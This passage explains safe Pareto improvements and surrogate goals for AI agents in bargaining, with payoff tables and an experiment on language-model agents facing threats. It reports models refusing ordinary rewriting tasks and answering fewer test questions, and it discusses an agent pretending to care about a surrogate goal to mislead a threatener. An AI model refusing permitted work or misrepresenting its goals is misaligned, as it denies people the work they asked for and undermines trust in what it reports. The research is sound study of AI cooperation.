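Surrogate goals are a special case of a more general idea, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalizes. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the players' representatives would reach if told to play a game Γ as well as they can. A modified game Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if every player is certain to get at least as much from Π(Γ′) as from Π(Γ), even if nobody knows what either outcome will be.

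In their example, two countries have discovered oil in the desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country that sends an army can overrun one that doesn't, so both will send one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a ruinous war. The countries could instead agree to tell their commissions not to send an army, and to treat conflicting demands for the desert as though they were as bad as war.

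| | Payoffs if both arm | What the unarmed commissions are told | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands, and only the result of a clash changes. If they would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, with each demanding the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the agreement raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. But the agreement is just as safe if the commissions would have clashed every time, or never.

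Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions for this. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the units of the payoffs. The second assumption is questionable because people do respond to labels. A commission that knows the war is imaginary may be bolder, unless its pay depends on avoiding the imaginary war.

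Sometimes only one player has to change anything, as when Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this may work where simply committing to refuse would not, because the other side may already be bound, by anger or concern for its reputation, to resist any commitment that leaves it worse off, but has no reason to resist one that doesn't.

Still, an SPI is guaranteed only to be better than the default. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for the whole approach, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on SPIs. Bob's surrogate goal cuts his average loss from $1,400 to $200. But if Alice responds to incentives, he would lose nothing with an agent that gave in slightly less than 25% of the time, because she would leave him alone. Bob can combine this policy with the surrogate goal. If Alice then threatens to burn money anyway,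 he loses about $125, compared with about $1,625 if his agent has no surrogate goal and she threatens adverts.

### A token game for Chicken

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) found SPIs that use commitments others can check only afterwards. In their token games, players first agree on what they will really do after each pair of symbolic choices, then make those choices, for example by writing "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players also agree on payments. The paper starts from a version of Chicken in which the second driver has a third option, Concede.

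| | Second driver dares | Swerves | Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects him to concede. But if he did, the two drivers would have a total of 8 to share, compared with at most 6 in any other outcome, and the token game uses this surplus.

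| Written choices | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays him 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays him 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays him 4 |
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery makes both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise |

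Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which moves it halfway to 5. Nobody loses by this, and a driver who would have got less than 5 gains.

The drivers keep a 5/12 chance of a crash, rather than agreeing never to crash, because the risk keeps their incentives the same. In both the original game and the token game, daring is the better choice for a driver who is more than 5/6 sure that the other will swerve. If the drivers had changed only the payoff from a crash, raising it to −2, being more than 3/5 sure would have been enough, and both would have dared more readily.

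If each driver is sure that the other will swerve, each expects 5. Both would reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, because it is worth only 3 to each. They can still accept the token game, which offers each driver the 5 he expects and protects him if he is wrong.

### How often such improvements exist

With payments, an SPI always exists if some outcome the players would never reach by default has a higher total payoff than all the outcomes they might reach, as Concede does. Otherwise, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove, an SPI requires a player who gets the same payoff in every possible outcome with the highest total. That payoff must be either the best or the worst he could get, and he must get a different payoff in some other possible outcome. Chicken without Concede meets this condition if the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for winning. His payoff in each outcome can then rise from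 *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2 while the second driver's payoffs stay the same.

The players can also agree to burn money, which can create an SPI where none existed. Raising one player's payoff sometimes unavoidably raises the other's too, and this would change the other player's incentives unless he destroyed the excess. However, if a two-player game has no SPI without burning money, any SPI that burning money creates will benefit only one player.

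In ordinary Chicken, where whichever driver wins gets 5, every outcome but the crash has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the drivers can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The drivers agree that if both write "Dare", they will swerve and pay him 24 between them, which leaves each with −9, as a crash would. They sell him this promise in advance and split the money. If he thinks each driver will dare one time in six, he should pay up to 24/36, or two-thirds. This works in nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary, as long as selling the promise doesn't affect how they play. For example, they mustn't learn the price before they play, since they could infer from it how likely the outsider thought a clash was.

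Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine options for each player, and searched them for SPIs.

| What the players can agree on | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| New instructions for their representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| A token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
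| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make SPIs five times as common, but in most of the added games one player gains nothing and so has no particular reason to take part. Both players can gain in about 13% of games. In 8% of all games they can both gain but prefer different SPIs, which gives them something new to bargain over. Hardly any random games resemble extortion, so these figures are useful for comparing the methods but not for estimating how many real threats they could make harmless.

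### Language-model agents facing threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether an AI agent built on a language model can be made to treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In a second version, the company instead threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

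The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer systems had long overtaken by the time the results appeared in April 2026. Before the researchers could test anything, they had to adjust the instructions, because some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They then compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
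- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, so that GPT-3.5 answered threats to burn money as it would have answered the ordinary ones;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

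The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning brought the responses to the two kinds of threat closest together. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the plain prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats.

An obvious strength of the three-step procedure is that, in the third step, the model doesn't know that Alice is only going to burn money. A model that knows this also knows that nobody will get hurt, and may refuse for that reason. If the first two steps go well, the model in the third step has to respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

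The three-step procedure also had the smallest side effects overall. The plain prompt changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, while the three-step procedure and fine-tuning had no measurable effect. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. In these scenarios, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by between 1% and 5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The plain prompt changed them by just over 5% when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they didn't. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests of ability, mainly because the model refused to answer more questions.

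These experiments tested only the target. No threatener chose between burning money and doing harm, so the experiments don't show that surrogate goals would deflect threateners. The agent's only options were to give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile adverts with adverts of its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Will the threatener believe it?

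Bob would do even better if his agent didn't care about burning money but Alice thought it did. She would then threaten to burn it, and the agent would ignore her. Alice can work this out, so she may suspect a trick and go back to making threats about adverts. Bob is then no worse off than if he had never tried a surrogate goal, as Baumann notes, but it hasn't helped him.

Bob can make up for some of Alice's doubt by accepting threats that cost her less to carry out, an option that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes. If Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is only pretending, she expects it to give in 36% of the time instead of 40%. Threatening to burn money is then as good for her as threatening adverts if she has to burn only $75.

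Baumann points out that it is hard to convince others that an agent has a surrogate goal, because people usually judge what others care about by what they do, and a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect the agent's behaviour unless somebody threatens it. Alice will therefore never see the agent going out of its way to stop money from burning. Doing so to convince her would waste Bob's resources. Letting her inspect the agent directly would be better, and may be possible with AI systems. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that such transparency might also make aggressive commitments more credible.

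### Will the other side demand more?

The AI Clippy declined to bargain using descending lists because its opponent might have demanded more once disagreement was less harmful. A player may refuse a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) for the same reason.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when players would nevertheless choose to take part. It considers programs that can read each other's code. Each program first bargains in its default way. If the defaults clash and both programs are set up to renegotiate, they look for an outcome that is better for both players. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for two people. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their own person's favourite,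 there is no meeting and both people get 0. Programs that renegotiate could settle on the third slot.

Willingness to renegotiate matters only if the original demands fail and both sides gain from renegotiating. So a player loses nothing by being willing, provided that others don't treat him worse for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if he is certain they won't, he will always do at least as well, by his own estimate, with a program that renegotiates.

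The two sides might still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. They show that a player can safely add outcomes that give the other side no more than its worst payoff from any efficient agreement, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. This is roughly what the other side would have got by conceding everything, so the offer shouldn't tempt it to hold out, much as with Yudkowsky's descending lists. If both players add these outcomes, each is guaranteed at least his own worst payoff from any efficient agreement. That is 1 in the meeting example and −1 in the original game of Chicken, where a crash gives −100. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players can't always count on more.

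But the guarantee only sets a minimum, and relying on it could make both drivers worse off. Suppose they know that if both go straight, each will get −1 instead of −100. Going straight then brings 5 if the other driver swerves and −1 if not, while swerving brings 0 or −1. Neither has any reason to swerve, so both end up with −1. Without the fallback, in the equilibrium where both randomise, fear of a crash would make them swerve most of the time, and each would average about −0.05.

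The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, treats this as an open problem. Its research agenda compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and acknowledges that one of the published programs offers its fallback too freely. One remedy is to take part only if the other side demands no more than it would have if you had stayed out. That isn't enough in Chicken, where both drivers might go straight anyway because each expects the other to take part. Some researchers therefore favour a stricter condition, that each side must demand only what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other would stay out. This is hard to verify because that situation never arose.

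Surrogate goals might avoid the problem if the agent adopts them before anyone decides how hard to bargain. If Bob sets the policy himself, knowing that burnt money can't hurt him, he will be tempted to tell his agent to refuse every demand. If he first gives the agent its new goal and then leaves the bargaining to it, the agent has as much to lose from burnt money as Bob had from the adverts, so it has no reason to bargain harder. Alice would then only need to check what the agent cares about, though the Center has not yet established whether that would be enough.
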